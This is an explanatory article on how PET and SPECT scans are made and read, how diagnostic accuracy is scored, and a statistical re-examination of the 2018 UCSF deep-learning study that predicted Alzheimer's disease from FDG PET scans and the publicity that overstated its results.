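# Human Oversight of Deep-Learning Readers of PET and SPECT Scans

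## PET and SPECT scans and how they are read

Positron emission tomography (PET) and single-photon emission computed tomography (SPECT) are medical scans that map how tissue is functioning, such as how much sugar it takes up, how much blood reaches it or whether a particular protein has built up in it. CT and MRI mainly show anatomy. Doctors use PET and SPECT to investigate dementia, Parkinson's disease, heart disease and cancer, and a nuclear medicine physician usually interprets the images. Researchers have also trained deep-learning programs to interpret them. In several published tests, the programs scored higher than the physicians. In the most famous, published in 2018, a network predicted Alzheimer's disease from brain scans years before the final diagnosis. A hospital that adopts such a program has to decide what the physician should still do, which depends on how the scans work,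 how physicians read them and what the test scores measure.

### From tracer to image

Every PET or SPECT scan starts with a tracer, a molecule that carries a radioactive atom. A technologist injects a small dose into a vein, the tracer collects in some tissues more than in others, and detectors outside the body pick up the radiation. In SPECT, according to IEEE's reference page *Nuclear Imaging*, a gamma camera rotates around the patient and a computer reconstructs a three-dimensional image from the recorded views. PET tracers emit positrons, the positively charged counterparts of electrons. Each positron soon meets an electron, and the two annihilate, producing a pair of photons that travel in opposite directions. When two detectors register a pair at almost the same instant, the decay must have happened somewhere on the line between them, and the computer builds the image from many such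 lines. Both kinds of scan produce a grid of numbers, one for each small cube of tissue, or voxel.

FDG PET maps sugar uptake with a radioactive form of glucose. Glucose supplies about 95 percent of the brain's energy, so uptake drops where nerve cells and their connections fail. Preparation also affects uptake. Under the European Association of Nuclear Medicine's guideline, Guedj, Varrone and colleagues (2021), *EANM procedure guidelines for brain PET imaging using [18F]FDG, version 3*, patients fast for at least four to six hours and then lie in a quiet, dim room without speaking or reading. Even closing the eyes can lower uptake in the visual cortex, which matters in diagnosing dementia with Lewy bodies. In cancer scans, the reader mostly looks for spots of unusually high uptake.

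Amyloid PET shows plaques, which are deposits of the protein amyloid and a hallmark of Alzheimer's disease. The tracers also bind to the brain's white matter in healthy people, so a normal scan shows a branching white-matter pattern with a clear edge against the grey cortex. Plaques in the cortex blur that edge. *The basics of PET molecular imaging in neurodegenerative disorders* (Bronte, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) reports that, when checked against brain tissue, the three approved tracers detected plaques in 91 to 98 percent of people who had them and gave a negative result in 89 to 100 percent of people who did not. The reader classifies the scan as positive or negative, although the amount of amyloid varies continuously. The Centiloid scale measures that amount, with 0 set at the level of people confidently free of amyloid and 100 at the level of the typical Alzheimer's patient. Values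 under 10 exclude amyloid pathology, values over 40 indicate it, and values in between are inconclusive. Plaques also occur in other conditions. Bronte and colleagues report them in 51 to 70 percent of people with dementia with Lewy bodies.

Tau PET shows tangles of a second protein, tau, which track the severity of dementia more closely than plaques do. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first tau tracer, flortaucipir, in 2020 and another, Tauklarify, in August 2026. *FDA Approves Tauklarify Tau PET Scan for Alzheimer Disease Evaluation* (Practical Neurology, 2026) reports that in the two reading studies behind the newer approval, which covered 617 people, readers agreed with the reference standard on 93 to 99 percent of negative cases but only 68 to 88 percent of positive ones. *FDA Approves Tauklarify (MK-6240) For Tau Pathology Detection in Alzheimer Disease* (Walters,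 2026) reports that agreement on positive cases was 80 to 88 percent in one study and 68 to 82 percent in the other.

DAT-SPECT shows the dopamine transporter, a molecule on the nerve endings that degenerate in Parkinson's disease. These endings lie in the striatum, a structure deep in each half of the brain. On a healthy scan the two striata look like a pair of commas. In Parkinson's disease the tails fade first, usually on the side opposite the worse symptoms, and leave two dots. The scan can separate Parkinson's disease from essential tremor, but Bronte and colleagues warn that it cannot reliably tell Parkinson's disease from other degenerative disorders with similar symptoms. A reader needs to know the patient's age and medication, because the signal falls by about 6 percent per decade of age. Drugs such as cocaine and the antidepressant bupropion also reduce it.

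Heart perfusion SPECT maps blood flow in the heart muscle, once at rest and once under stress from exercise or a drug that mimics it. According to the American Heart Association's *Single Photon Emission Computed Tomography (SPECT)*, flow that is normal at rest but not after exercise may mean a blocked coronary artery. According to *The Role of Myocardial Perfusion Imaging*, reduced flow in the same area on both scans points to scar, or to muscle so starved of blood that it has largely stopped working.

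### How a physician reads a brain scan

The physician starts by examining the scan by eye. On an FDG PET scan, they first check for artefacts, because patient movement can produce a patch of low uptake that looks real. They then look at which regions have low uptake, how low it is, and whether the left and right sides differ. Guedj and colleagues advise viewing the scan alongside a recent MRI or CT, since a shrunken or stroke-damaged region takes up less sugar whatever the cause.

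Next the physician compares the patient with a database of healthy people of similar age. Age matters because ordinary ageing lowers uptake too, most of all in frontal and parietal areas, as *Neuropathology, Neuroimaging, and Fluid Biomarkers in Alzheimer's Disease* describes. Software aligns the patient's brain with a standard template and computes a z-score for each voxel or region:

z = (patient's uptake − average uptake in healthy people) ÷ standard deviation in healthy people

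If healthy people average 1.20 in a region with a standard deviation of 0.08, a patient at 1.00 has a z-score of −2.5, well below the normal range. In *18F-FDG PET can effectively rule out conversion to dementia*, two physicians combined their visual reading with a voxel-by-voxel comparison of this kind against 75 healthy people from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). Developers have trained most of the deep-learning models for this task on ADNI, a North American research cohort.

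Nuclear medicine physicians were using software to help read scans well before deep learning arrived. In their guideline, Guedj and colleagues make visual reading the mandatory first step and treat the z-score map as support. They write that automated comparison reduces false alarms, and they recommend it especially for less skilled readers. They also warn that the processing can create artefacts and that comparison with a database of people scanned under different conditions can be misleading.

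The last step is a report to the doctor who requested the scan. It describes the abnormal regions, notes anything that limits confidence, such as movement or high blood sugar, and answers the clinical question. If the scan fits an accepted disease pattern, the report also gives the most probable diagnosis in light of the patient's symptoms. The referring doctor then weighs the report with the other evidence, because no single test can establish Alzheimer's disease, according to the radiology societies' patient page *Alzheimer's Disease*. In the large American study *Amyloid PET and clinical management in a diverse, cognitively impaired population*, dementia specialists, not the imaging physicians, gave patients their results.

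Trained physicians disagree on a fair number of these scans. In *Combination of amyloid and FDG PET for the prediction of short-term conversion*, two specialists separately read the same FDG PET scans, both using a normal database. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Any comparison between physicians and a program therefore depends partly on which physicians took part.

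### The Alzheimer's pattern, and why it overlaps with MCI

On FDG PET, Alzheimer's disease typically lowers uptake in the posterior cingulate cortex and neighbouring precuneus, on the inner surface of the brain towards the back, and in the parietal and temporal cortex at the sides. Uptake in the frontal lobes falls later, while the areas for movement, sensation and vision are relatively spared. *PET-CT in brain disorders* describes a similar pattern in dementia with Lewy bodies, which also affects the back of the brain but often spares the posterior cingulate and may involve the visual cortex. A reader who doesn't know the patient's symptoms may be unable to distinguish the patterns of Parkinson's disease, Alzheimer's disease and dementia with Lewy bodies. The pattern also varies among patients with Alzheimer's disease. For example, those whose main difficulty is with language tend to have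 low uptake on the left side.

Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) is a measurable decline in memory or thinking that does not yet disrupt daily life. The label describes how well a person functions, not the cause, so one person with MCI may have early Alzheimer's disease, another may have a different brain disease, and a third may have depression and never develop dementia. Alzheimer's also has no visible starting point. Van Oostveen and de Lange (2021), in *Imaging Techniques in Alzheimer's Disease*, put the first changes in the brain up to thirty years before symptoms, with uptake falling gradually as the disease advances. At the MCI stage, uptake in the posterior cingulate may have fallen so little that it is still within the healthy range.

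A clearly normal scan is more useful at this stage than a faintly abnormal one, which is harder for a physician or a program to act on. Guedj and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 10 percent of patients with a normal FDG PET scan progress to degenerative dementia within three years.

### Scoring a reader

In a reader study, physicians, or physicians and a model, interpret the same set of scans. The researchers score each reading against a reference standard, the diagnosis they treat as correct. For MCI, the reference standard is often the diagnosis after several years of follow-up. In an invented example, 30 of 100 MCI patients later develop Alzheimer's disease.

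| Reading | Developed Alzheimer's disease | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 27 | 14 | 41 |
| Negative | 3 | 56 | 59 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the reader identifies, here 27 of 30, or 90 percent. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the reader clears, here 56 of 70, or 80 percent. Positive predictive value is the share of positive readings that are correct, here 27 of 41, or 66 percent. This last figure depends on how common the disease is among the people scanned. If only 10 of the 100 patients were going to develop the disease, a reader with the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 9 correct positives and 18 false ones, and the positive predictive value would fall to 33 percent.

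Van Oostveen and de Lange report a large study by Silverman and colleagues in which FDG PET had a sensitivity of 94 percent and a specificity of 73 percent for Alzheimer's disease. Among patients with questionable or mild dementia, the figures were 95 and 71 percent. The readings missed few cases of the disease but wrongly identified it in more than a quarter of the patients who did not have it.

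A model usually produces a score, for example between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a scan counts as positive. Suppose the table comes from a threshold of 0.5. At 0.7, the model might find only 21 of the 30 patients with the disease but clear 63 of the 70 without it (70 percent sensitivity, 90 percent specificity). At 0.3, it might find 29 and clear 42 (97 percent sensitivity, 60 percent specificity). The ROC curve plots these pairs for every threshold, and the AUC is the area under that curve. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Connecting the three invented points and the corners of the graph with straight lines gives an area of about 0.89.

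The AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a clinic uses a single threshold, which gives one pair of sensitivity and specificity values called an operating point. A physician who answers only yes or no also has a single operating point. Researchers can plot a curve for the physician if they also ask how confident each answer is.

### How a convolutional network learns

Most of the models in this field are convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through layers of small filters. A filter is a block of numbers that slides across the scan. At each position, the program multiplies the filter's numbers by the voxel values beneath them and adds up the results, producing a map of where a simple feature occurs, such as an edge between bright and dim tissue. The next layer applies its own filters to those maps, so later layers respond to larger arrangements, and the final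 layer turns them into a score for each diagnosis. The program learns the filters' numbers through training, starting from arbitrary values. It scores a scan whose diagnosis the developers have supplied, measures how far the score is from that label, and adjusts every number slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times over the whole collection of scans. The developers then test the network on scans they held back or, in a more demanding test called external validation, on patients from a source that supplied none of the training data.

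The network therefore learns to reproduce its labels, including any wrong diagnoses. It can also learn to use other features that correlate with a label, such as the traces a particular scanner leaves in the image.

Some hospitals and researchers use networks to clean up images from low-dose scans, so a network can affect a reading before anyone has classified anything. *Towards Integrated Clinical-Computational Nuclear Medicine* (Farhadi, Esfahani and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation of tumour scans in which the cleaned-up images looked excellent but lacked lesions that were visible at full dose. A physician who sees only the cleaned-up image cannot tell that lesions are missing.

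### Four arrangements that "oversight" can mean

Farhadi and colleagues want physicians to stay "in the loop" because models can be biased, fail unexpectedly or misread the context. Many writers on medical AI use this phrase, but it doesn't specify how many scans the physician reads, or when. In practice, it can mean four quite different things.

The physician can read the scan first and commit to an opinion, which the model then checks. The physician looks again wherever the two readings differ. This keeps the physician's first reading independent of the model, but it saves no time, and it improves the result only if the physician can tell which reading is right.

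Alternatively, the physician reads the scan with the model's output beside it, as a score or a coloured map. This is quicker, but it exposes the physician to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Nobody can tell afterwards what the physician would have concluded alone.

A third option is for the model to read every scan and refer some to a physician, typically those with scores near the threshold. Suppose a hospital let the hypothetical model decide every scan that scored below 0.3 or above 0.7. The physician would read 29 scans instead of 100. Among the other 71, which no physician would check, one patient who was going to develop Alzheimer's disease would get a negative result, and seven who were not would get a positive one.

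Finally, the model can read alone while physicians audit a sample of its finished readings. At a threshold of 0.5, the invented model makes 17 errors in 100 scans, so a random audit of ten would contain one or two errors on average. The auditor might not recognise them, because the correct answer for a patient with MCI may not be known for years. Until then, the auditor can only compare the model's reading with a physician's.

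## The 2018 study in which a network beat nuclear medicine physicians

The best-known claim that a program outperforms physicians at reading these scans comes from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). In *A Deep Learning Model to Predict a Diagnosis of Alzheimer Disease*, Ding, Sohn and colleagues (2019) trained a convolutional network on FDG PET scans from ADNI and compared it with nuclear medicine physicians on scans of 40 UCSF patients. The network identified all seven patients whose final diagnosis was Alzheimer's disease, while the physicians identified four.

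*Radiology* published the article online on 6 November 2018 and in print in February 2019. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), which publishes the journal, later gave the article its annual prize for the journal's best original paper. In RSNA's announcement (2019), Jae Ho Sohn, the radiology resident who accepted the prize, said that the high numbers surprised him but that he "already knew AI was going to be more effective than humans." In the published counts, however, the network and the physicians were right equally often about whether a patient had Alzheimer's disease, and the physicians were right more often on the full three-way diagnosis.

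### From scan to three probabilities

Ding and colleagues started with 2,109 scans of 1,002 ADNI participants, taken between May 2005 and January 2017. They labeled each scan with the participant's diagnosis at the end of follow-up (484 scans for Alzheimer's disease, 861 for MCI and 764 for neither). A scan of someone with only slight memory problems therefore counted as an Alzheimer's scan if doctors later diagnosed the disease. A network trained on these labels can learn to predict a diagnosis before doctors make it.

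The researchers trained the network on 1,921 scans from 899 people and kept 188 scans from the other 103 for a first test. Splitting the scans by person matters because two scans of the same brain look alike, and a network could score well just by matching them.

The network they chose, Inception V3, takes two-dimensional images, but a PET scan is three-dimensional. To flatten each scan, their software resampled it to 2-millimetre voxels and separated the brain from the background. It then found the highest and lowest horizontal slices that contained more than 100 square centimetres of brain, picked 16 evenly spaced slices across that range, and arranged them in a 4 × 4 grid measuring 512 pixels on each side, with the top of the brain in the upper left corner. This discards the tissue between the chosen slices and can place neighbouring slices far apart. For example, the fourth slice is at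 the right end of the top row, and the fifth is at the left end of the next.

The network received nothing except this picture. It had no z-score map and did not have the patient's age, which the physicians did see.

The researchers started with a version of Inception V3 that had already been trained to classify everyday photographs from ImageNet, a collection of 14 million images in 1,000 categories. Its early filters already responded to edges and textures, and fine-tuning on PET grids adapted them to brain scans. This is a common approach when a medical collection is small. With fewer than 900 people to learn from, a network of this size can memorise its training pictures. To make that harder, the researchers randomly shifted the pictures by up to 10 percent and zoomed them by up to 8 percent. They also used dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's internal signals at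 each training step. In this case, it switched off 60 percent of the signals entering the final layers.

For each scan, the finished network produced three probabilities, one per diagnosis, and its answer was the diagnosis with the highest probability. If a scan scored 0.40 for Alzheimer's disease, 0.35 for MCI and 0.25 for neither, the answer would be Alzheimer's disease, even though the other two probabilities add up to 0.60. This rule sets an operating point that nobody chose with patients in mind.

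### Forty patients and five physicians

The 40 test patients had come to UCSF with memory complaints between 2006 and 2016 and had FDG PET scans there as part of their care. None took part in ADNI, so this was an external validation, although a small one. At the end of follow-up, seven had a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, seven had MCI and 26 had neither. The reference standard was an autopsy for one patient and a doctor's clinical diagnosis, which can be wrong, for the other 39.

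The groups also differed in ways unrelated to the disease. Twelve of the 14 patients with Alzheimer's disease or MCI were men, compared with 11 of the 26 with neither. In ADNI, too, men made up 59 percent of the patients with Alzheimer's disease but 46 percent of the people with neither diagnosis. A network could in principle detect sex from a brain scan and use it as a clue to the diagnosis. The results show no sign of this, but 40 patients are too few to rule it out.

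The study's most quoted number after the 100 percent sensitivity is 75.8 months, which is the average follow-up of all 40 patients but has been presented as the average time by which the network's prediction preceded the final diagnosis. The 40 include 33 patients who never received an Alzheimer's diagnosis. For the seven who did, the average follow-up was 82.1 months. More importantly, follow-up runs to the patient's last examination rather than the first diagnosis, so a patient diagnosed after three years and followed for another four would count as seven years. The lead time is therefore shorter than the follow-up for any patient examined again after diagnosis, and the published figures do not show by how much. There was some lead according to Sohn, who said that the patients had something "a little bit off" when scanned but no Alzheimer's diagnosis yet (Orenstein 2019, in *Head Start*).

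Three board-certified nuclear medicine physicians with 36, 14 and 5 years of experience read the 40 scans independently. They examined each scan by eye and then analysed it region by region with commercial software. Along with the scan, they saw the patient's name and age and the date, but no symptoms, memory tests or MRI. If their visual readings differed, two more physicians, with 13 years and 1 year of experience, read the scan, and the majority of the five decided. The paper does not explain what happened if the five split two, two and one among the three diagnoses.

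All five physicians are co-authors of the study. One of them, Benjamin Franc, was its senior author and, according to RSNA, one of the two colleagues who brought the idea to Sohn. It is unclear whether this favoured the network or the physicians. The physicians knew they were the benchmark for their own group's program, but they also worked at the hospital that had scanned the patients and could see the names, so they might have remembered a case.

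### Recounting the results

The first five rows below come from Ding and colleagues. The last two are sums calculated here from their counts.

| | Network | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with Alzheimer's disease identified | 7 of 7 (100%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Patients without Alzheimer's disease cleared of it | 27 of 33 (82%) | 30 of 33 (91%) |
| Alzheimer's readings that were correct | 7 of 13 (54%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
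| Patients with MCI identified | 3 of 7 (43%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| Patients with neither identified | 9 of 26 (35%) | 20 of 26 (77%) |
| Correct on Alzheimer's disease or not (calculated here) | 34 of 40 (85%) | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| Correct on the three-way diagnosis (calculated here) | 19 of 40 (48%) | 25 of 40 (63%) |

On the yes-or-no question of Alzheimer's disease, the network found three patients whom the physicians missed but raised three more false alarms, so both got the same number of cases right. Equal totals do not make them equally useful, because a missed case and a false alarm have different consequences. A reader can also get a high total by always answering no. One who never diagnosed Alzheimer's disease would have been right in 33 cases, and one who labelled every patient "neither" would have scored 26 on the three-way diagnosis, more than either the network or the physicians.

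Readers can reconstruct the network's errors from the published counts. Of the 26 patients with neither diagnosis, it classified nine correctly, 14 as having MCI and three as having Alzheimer's disease. Of the seven with MCI, it classified three correctly, three as having Alzheimer's disease and one as having neither. A clinic that used the three-way output unchanged would have needlessly worried 17 of the 26 patients with neither condition.

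The counts allow two possible breakdowns of the physicians' readings. In both, the physicians labelled at least two of the three Alzheimer's patients they missed as having MCI, so they cleared at most one patient who went on to develop the disease. By the study's scoring, the network identified seven Alzheimer's patients and the physicians four, but most of the patients the physicians missed had been placed just one category too low. In a memory clinic, a patient with MCI would normally come back for another examination.

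Neither the network nor the physicians could recognise mild cognitive impairment (MCI). The network's AUC was 0.52, close to chance, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.71. MCI has many possible causes, so there may be no single pattern for a network to learn.

The network was much better at ranking patients by their risk of Alzheimer's disease, with an AUC of 0.98. The seven patients with the disease and the 33 without it form 231 pairs, and this AUC means that the network ordered all but about five of them correctly. That is enough to work out how it would have done with a stricter threshold that allowed only three false alarms, the number the physicians had. Any Alzheimer's patient it missed at that threshold would have scored below at least four patients without the disease. Two such patients would account for eight wrongly ordered pairs, more than the AUC allows. The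 network would therefore have found at least six of the seven, while the physicians found four. This is the best evidence in the study for the claim that the network outperformed them.

However, someone would have had to choose that threshold in advance, and the study's results give reason to doubt that they could have. On the 188 ADNI scans held back from training, the network had a sensitivity of 81 percent (29 of 36) and a specificity of 94 percent (143 of 152). At UCSF, with the same rule, its sensitivity was 100 percent and its specificity 82 percent. The share of patients with Alzheimer's disease was nearly the same in the two tests, 19 and 18 percent, but the network classified 20 percent of the ADNI scans and 33 percent of the UCSF scans as Alzheimer's disease. Some of this may be chance. If it is not, the network was biased towards Alzheimer's disease on the new hospital's scans,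 which would raise sensitivity and lower specificity. Ding and colleagues list calibration, which means adjusting a model's scores to match real frequencies, among the steps needed before clinical use.

### Was the difference larger than chance?

The network identified all seven patients, but so small a sample leaves its true sensitivity uncertain. The paper gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 65 to 100 percent. If the true sensitivity were 81 percent, as on the ADNI scans, the network would still identify all seven about 23 percent of the time (0.81 to the seventh power). At 65 percent, it would do so about 5 percent of the time.

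The physicians' result, four out of seven, is just as uncertain. Wilson's formula, a standard method for small samples, gives it an interval of 25 to 84 percent and reproduces the paper's interval for the network. The two intervals overlap between 65 and 84 percent.

The physicians' 57 percent sensitivity is also low for FDG PET. Ding and colleagues cite pooled figures of 90 percent sensitivity and 89 percent specificity for identifying mild Alzheimer's disease as the cause of a patient's symptoms. A harder task is a more likely explanation for the gap than bad luck, since a reader with 90 percent sensitivity would find four or fewer of seven patients less than 3 percent of the time. The pooled figures are for finding the cause of symptoms that patients already had, whereas the UCSF physicians had to predict a diagnosis years ahead from the scan alone.

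The researchers nevertheless reported a statistically significant difference. They used bootstrapping to draw a 95 percent confidence band around the network's ROC curve. Software drew a new group of patients at random from the original group many times, allowing the same patient to be picked more than once, and recomputed the curve each time to see how much it moved. The researchers then plotted the physicians' sensitivity and specificity as a point on the same graph and judged the difference significant because the point fell outside the band.

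This criterion accounts for uncertainty in the network's performance but not in the physicians'. The band shows how much the network's curve might move with other patients. The physicians' point would move as well, but the criterion treats 57 percent as their exact sensitivity.

The band is also unreliable. The researchers used 200 random draws, while the developers of the pROC software recommend at least 2,000 for confidence intervals and 10,000 for more precision. Every draw also reuses the same seven Alzheimer's patients, a more serious problem that more draws would not solve. If all seven have high scores, the simulation never includes the kind of patient the network would miss. *Compute the confidence interval of a ROC curve*, a page in the pROC manual, warns that when the AUC is exactly 1, the software reports a misleading interval of zero width. The network's AUC was 0.98, close to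 that extreme.

Because the network and the physicians read the same scans, a paired test suits the data better. The usual choice is McNemar's test, which Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, explain and compare in several versions. It ignores every patient on whom both sides were right or both were wrong, because those cases cannot show which is better. Among the seven Alzheimer's patients, this leaves three, and the network was right about all of them. If the two sides were equally good, each disagreement would be like the toss of a fair coin. The chance that three tosses all favour the same side, whichever side that is, is

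p = 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25

Two equally good readers would thus differ by this much one time in four. Fagerland and colleagues consider this exact test too cautious and prefer the mid-p version, which gives 0.125 here. The large-sample version gives 0.08. None of the three p-values is below the conventional limit of 0.05. For the exact test to fall below it, the network would have had to be right in six disagreements and wrong in none (p = 0.03), so the physicians would have had to miss six of the seven patients. The physicians' advantage on false alarms, three against six, is not significant on the exact test either.

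The test set included only seven Alzheimer's patients, so it could hardly have revealed anything short of a huge difference between the network and the physicians. The results therefore do not show that the two were equally good. The network may well have been better at spotting early Alzheimer's disease, but the size of any advantage is unknown.

### What the saliency maps showed

If the network did find something in the scans that physicians overlook, it would be valuable to know what. Physicians could learn to look for it, and a supervising physician could check whether it was present in a particular patient. The researchers used saliency maps to try to identify it.

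For each pixel, a saliency map shows how much the score for Alzheimer's disease would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The software computes this from the same derivatives that it uses in training. The 2026 review *Explainable AI in Healthcare* says the values reflect how sensitive the output is to each input pixel. Pixels with a large effect stand out on the map, but it does not show why they matter or what combination of them the network responds to.

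Ding and colleagues averaged the maps over each test set. The strongest signal was in the tenth and eleventh of the 16 slices, counting from the top of the brain. They linked it to the parietal and temporal regions, where Alzheimer's disease typically lowers sugar uptake. The rest of the signal was scattered over the whole brain, and they listed their failure to extract a marker from it that a person could use among the study's limitations. But they also thought the network's use of the whole brain could be a strength, because it might pick up faint, widespread changes that a physician who inspects one region after another would miss.

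The maps don't establish the favourable reading, though it is plausible. A scattered map would be expected if the network had learned a diffuse disease pattern, but also if it relied partly on head size, image noise or the scanner, or if the map itself were unreliable. *Signal or noise*, a 2026 study of networks that classify heart tracings, tested that last possibility by gradually replacing a network's learned values with random ones. A map that reflects what the network has learned should then become unrecognisable. With most methods it did, but plain saliency maps kept some resemblance to the originals even after the researchers had randomised the whole network, so part of what these maps show doesn't depend on training. The UCSF maps were of this plain type, though the result for heart tracings may not carry over to brain scans.

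Carolyn Meltzer, then head of radiology at Emory University, had faced the same difficulty before deep learning. She told Orenstein that some fifteen years earlier her team had used machine learning to distinguish the MRI scans of people with schizophrenia from those of healthy people. The method separated the two groups completely, and the result held up in a small new set of scans. But the team could not tell whether the features it relied on had a basis in physiology or would still work on a different scanner. She called the UCSF study very promising but advised caution in interpreting it.

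A physician supervising this network has only a probability and a diffuse map to work with. If the network classifies a scan as Alzheimer's disease but the physician reads it as normal, the map shows no specific finding to re-examine, so the physician must either trust the probability or ignore it.

### How the result became "100 percent accurate"

RSNA's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Predicts Alzheimer's Years Before Diagnosis* (2018), overstated the journal's claim by listing among its main points that the algorithm was "100 percent accurate in its predictions." Further down, it correctly gave the figure as sensitivity and included Sohn's caution about the small test set. A program that diagnosed Alzheimer's disease in everyone would also have a sensitivity of 100 percent. The network's accuracy, the share of all patients it classified correctly, was 85 percent for the presence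 or absence of Alzheimer's disease and 48 percent for the three-way diagnosis.

The NZ Herald repeated the 100 percent accuracy figure. Clarkson (2019) wrote in *AI detects Alzheimer's early signs*, an article in the magazine of the British charity Alzheimer's Society, that the program had assessed all 40 scans correctly. The trade publication Fierce Biotech's *Imaging AI spots and predicts Alzheimer's signs 6 years early* presented the 75.8 months as a lead over radiologists, though the physicians in the study had read the same scans as the network.

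In UCSF's news release, Dana Smith reported that the algorithm identified 92 percent of the patients who developed Alzheimer's disease in the first test and 98 percent in the second. Smith had misread the AUCs, 0.92 and 0.98, as sensitivities. The actual sensitivities were 81 and 100 percent, and 98 percent was impossible in the second test because only seven of its patients developed the disease.

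### The limits that the researchers stated

Ding and colleagues described their work more cautiously than its publicity did. They called it a pilot study and noted that their 40 patients were a small, highly selected group. Each patient had been referred to a memory clinic and had a neurologist who thought a PET scan would help. The researchers thought this excluded most patients with other brain diseases, such as stroke. ADNI also supplied no scans of other degenerative dementias for training. The network could classify a scan only as "Alzheimer's disease," "MCI" or "neither," so it had no correct category for a patient with, say, dementia with Lewy bodies, whose scan can look much like an Alzheimer's scan.

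They also warned that two of the three labels could change over time. A patient with MCI at the last examination might develop Alzheimer's disease a year later, and longer follow-up would then show that an apparent false positive was correct. Three of the network's six false positives were in patients with MCI, so its specificity could be somewhat higher than measured. It could also be lower in other settings, because the test included none of the other dementias that the network is most likely to mistake for Alzheimer's disease.

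Outside experts raised much the same objections on the day of publication in *expert reaction to study looking at AI technology, brain imaging*, a collection of comments for journalists from the Science Media Centre. David Llewellyn of the University of Exeter noted that leaving out other types of dementia had made the task easier. Derek Hill of University College London thought ADNI was unrepresentative of memory clinics because it already excludes many of the difficult cases. He added that many experts would doubt whether FDG PET is enough for a diagnosis, because it shows neither amyloid nor tau. The statistical geneticist Maryam Shoai argued that the training and test scans came from essentially the same pool. That is true of the 188 ADNI scans but less fair to the 40 from UCSF, which came from a different source and from somewhat younger patients.

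The study tested its network unusually well for its field. *Stage-stratified benefits of AI-radiomics PET in early Alzheimer's disease*, a 2026 systematic review of nine studies of AI and PET, found that only two had used an independent test set.

Ding and colleagues wrote that larger, prospective tests on outside patients were needed before any clinical use. In a prospective test, researchers enrol patients before anyone knows the outcome and ideally fix the network and its threshold in advance, so that nobody can choose the threshold that gives the best results afterwards. Retests on existing scans from elsewhere have given lower scores. In *Validating Deep Models for Alzheimer's 18F-FDG PET Diagnosis Across Populations* (2025), Massaroli, Chaves and colleagues trained the same architecture on ADNI. It reached an AUC of 0.96 there but only 0.73 and 0.82 on two sets of scans from Buenos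 Aires.

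## Sensitivity, specificity and the cost of each kind of error

In the 2018 study, the network found more of the Alzheimer's patients than the physicians did, but the physicians correctly ruled out the disease in more of the people without it. This can happen even when two readers are equally skilled, because the one who diagnoses on weaker evidence will catch more disease and raise more false alarms. To choose between such readers, a clinic also has to know how common the disease is among its patients and how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm.

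### What a lower threshold costs

The invented model from the first section scored 100 patients with MCI, 30 of whom later developed Alzheimer's disease. Lowering its threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 finds six more of the 30 and adds seven false alarms, a little over one per extra case. Lowering it further to 0.3 finds only two more and adds 14 false alarms, or seven per extra case. A clinic that considers a miss three times as bad as a false alarm should therefore use 0.5, while one that considers it ten times as bad should use 0.3. The AUC is the same for both clinics, so neither can use it to choose a threshold.

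The AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a test on 894 women, ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUC, but no woman would then reach the 10 percent threshold that doctors often use for more extensive surgery. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful.

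A program can have a high AUC and still miss many patients. *Reliability and diagnostic performance of an automated MRI-based classifier compared with radiologists* (Zholshybek, Abdurakhmanova and colleagues, 2026) tested two radiologists and a program on MRI scans of 18 Alzheimer's patients and 20 healthy people. The program assigns probabilities to seven diagnoses, adding up to 100 percent. Its AUC was 0.90, against 0.71 and 0.62 for the radiologists. Yet when the researchers took the most probable diagnosis as its answer, it identified only 56 percent of the Alzheimer's patients (the radiologists identified 36 and 46 percent). On average, it gave the Alzheimer's patients a 42 percent probability of the disease and the healthy people 12 percent. A threshold between those averages would probably have worked well, but a probability of 42 percent is not always the highest of the seven. In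 four of the patients, the program gave dementia with Lewy bodies a higher probability than Alzheimer's.

### The same rule on different patients

The network that Ding and colleagues tested followed the same rule, which does not correspond to any single threshold. A scan given an Alzheimer's probability of 0.40 may or may not be classified as Alzheimer's, depending on how the other 0.60 is divided among the other classes.

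Between the ADNI scans and the hospital's, sensitivity rose from 81 to 100 percent and specificity fell from 94 to 82 percent. The network's ranking of patients had improved, with the AUC rising from 0.92 to 0.98, but its false-alarm rate had tripled. If the true rate were the same in both groups, chance would produce an excess this large at the hospital about 3 percent of the time. (This calculation treats the 188 ADNI scans as independent. They came from 103 people, so the evidence for a real change is somewhat weaker.)

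An operating point can move like this when a model's calibration changes. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match real frequencies, so that about 30 percent of the patients given a 30 percent probability of disease have it. On the ADNI scans, the network produced almost as many Alzheimer's readings as there were cases. At the hospital it produced nearly twice as many readings as cases, a rough sign that its probabilities there were too high.

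A common cause of miscalibration is a difference in disease prevalence between the training data and the clinic, because a model's probabilities reflect the prevalence in its training data. Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, give a hypothetical example from breast imaging. A model is trained on patients of whom 10 percent belong in the more suspicious of two categories, and it gives a new image a 30 percent probability of being in that category. At a clinic where 40 percent of patients belong in it, the same image should get 72 percent, which makes the more suspicious category the more likely one. The odds of that category are six times higher at the clinic (2 to 3 instead of 1 to 9), so the odds for this image also rise sixfold, from 0.43 to 2.57.

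The difference in disease rate cannot explain the result at the hospital. Alzheimer's scans made up 23 percent of the ADNI collection and 18 percent of the hospital's, so correcting for the rate would have lowered the network's probabilities at the hospital. If only the rate had differed, they should already have been lower there. Different scanners, younger patients or chance are more likely reasons.

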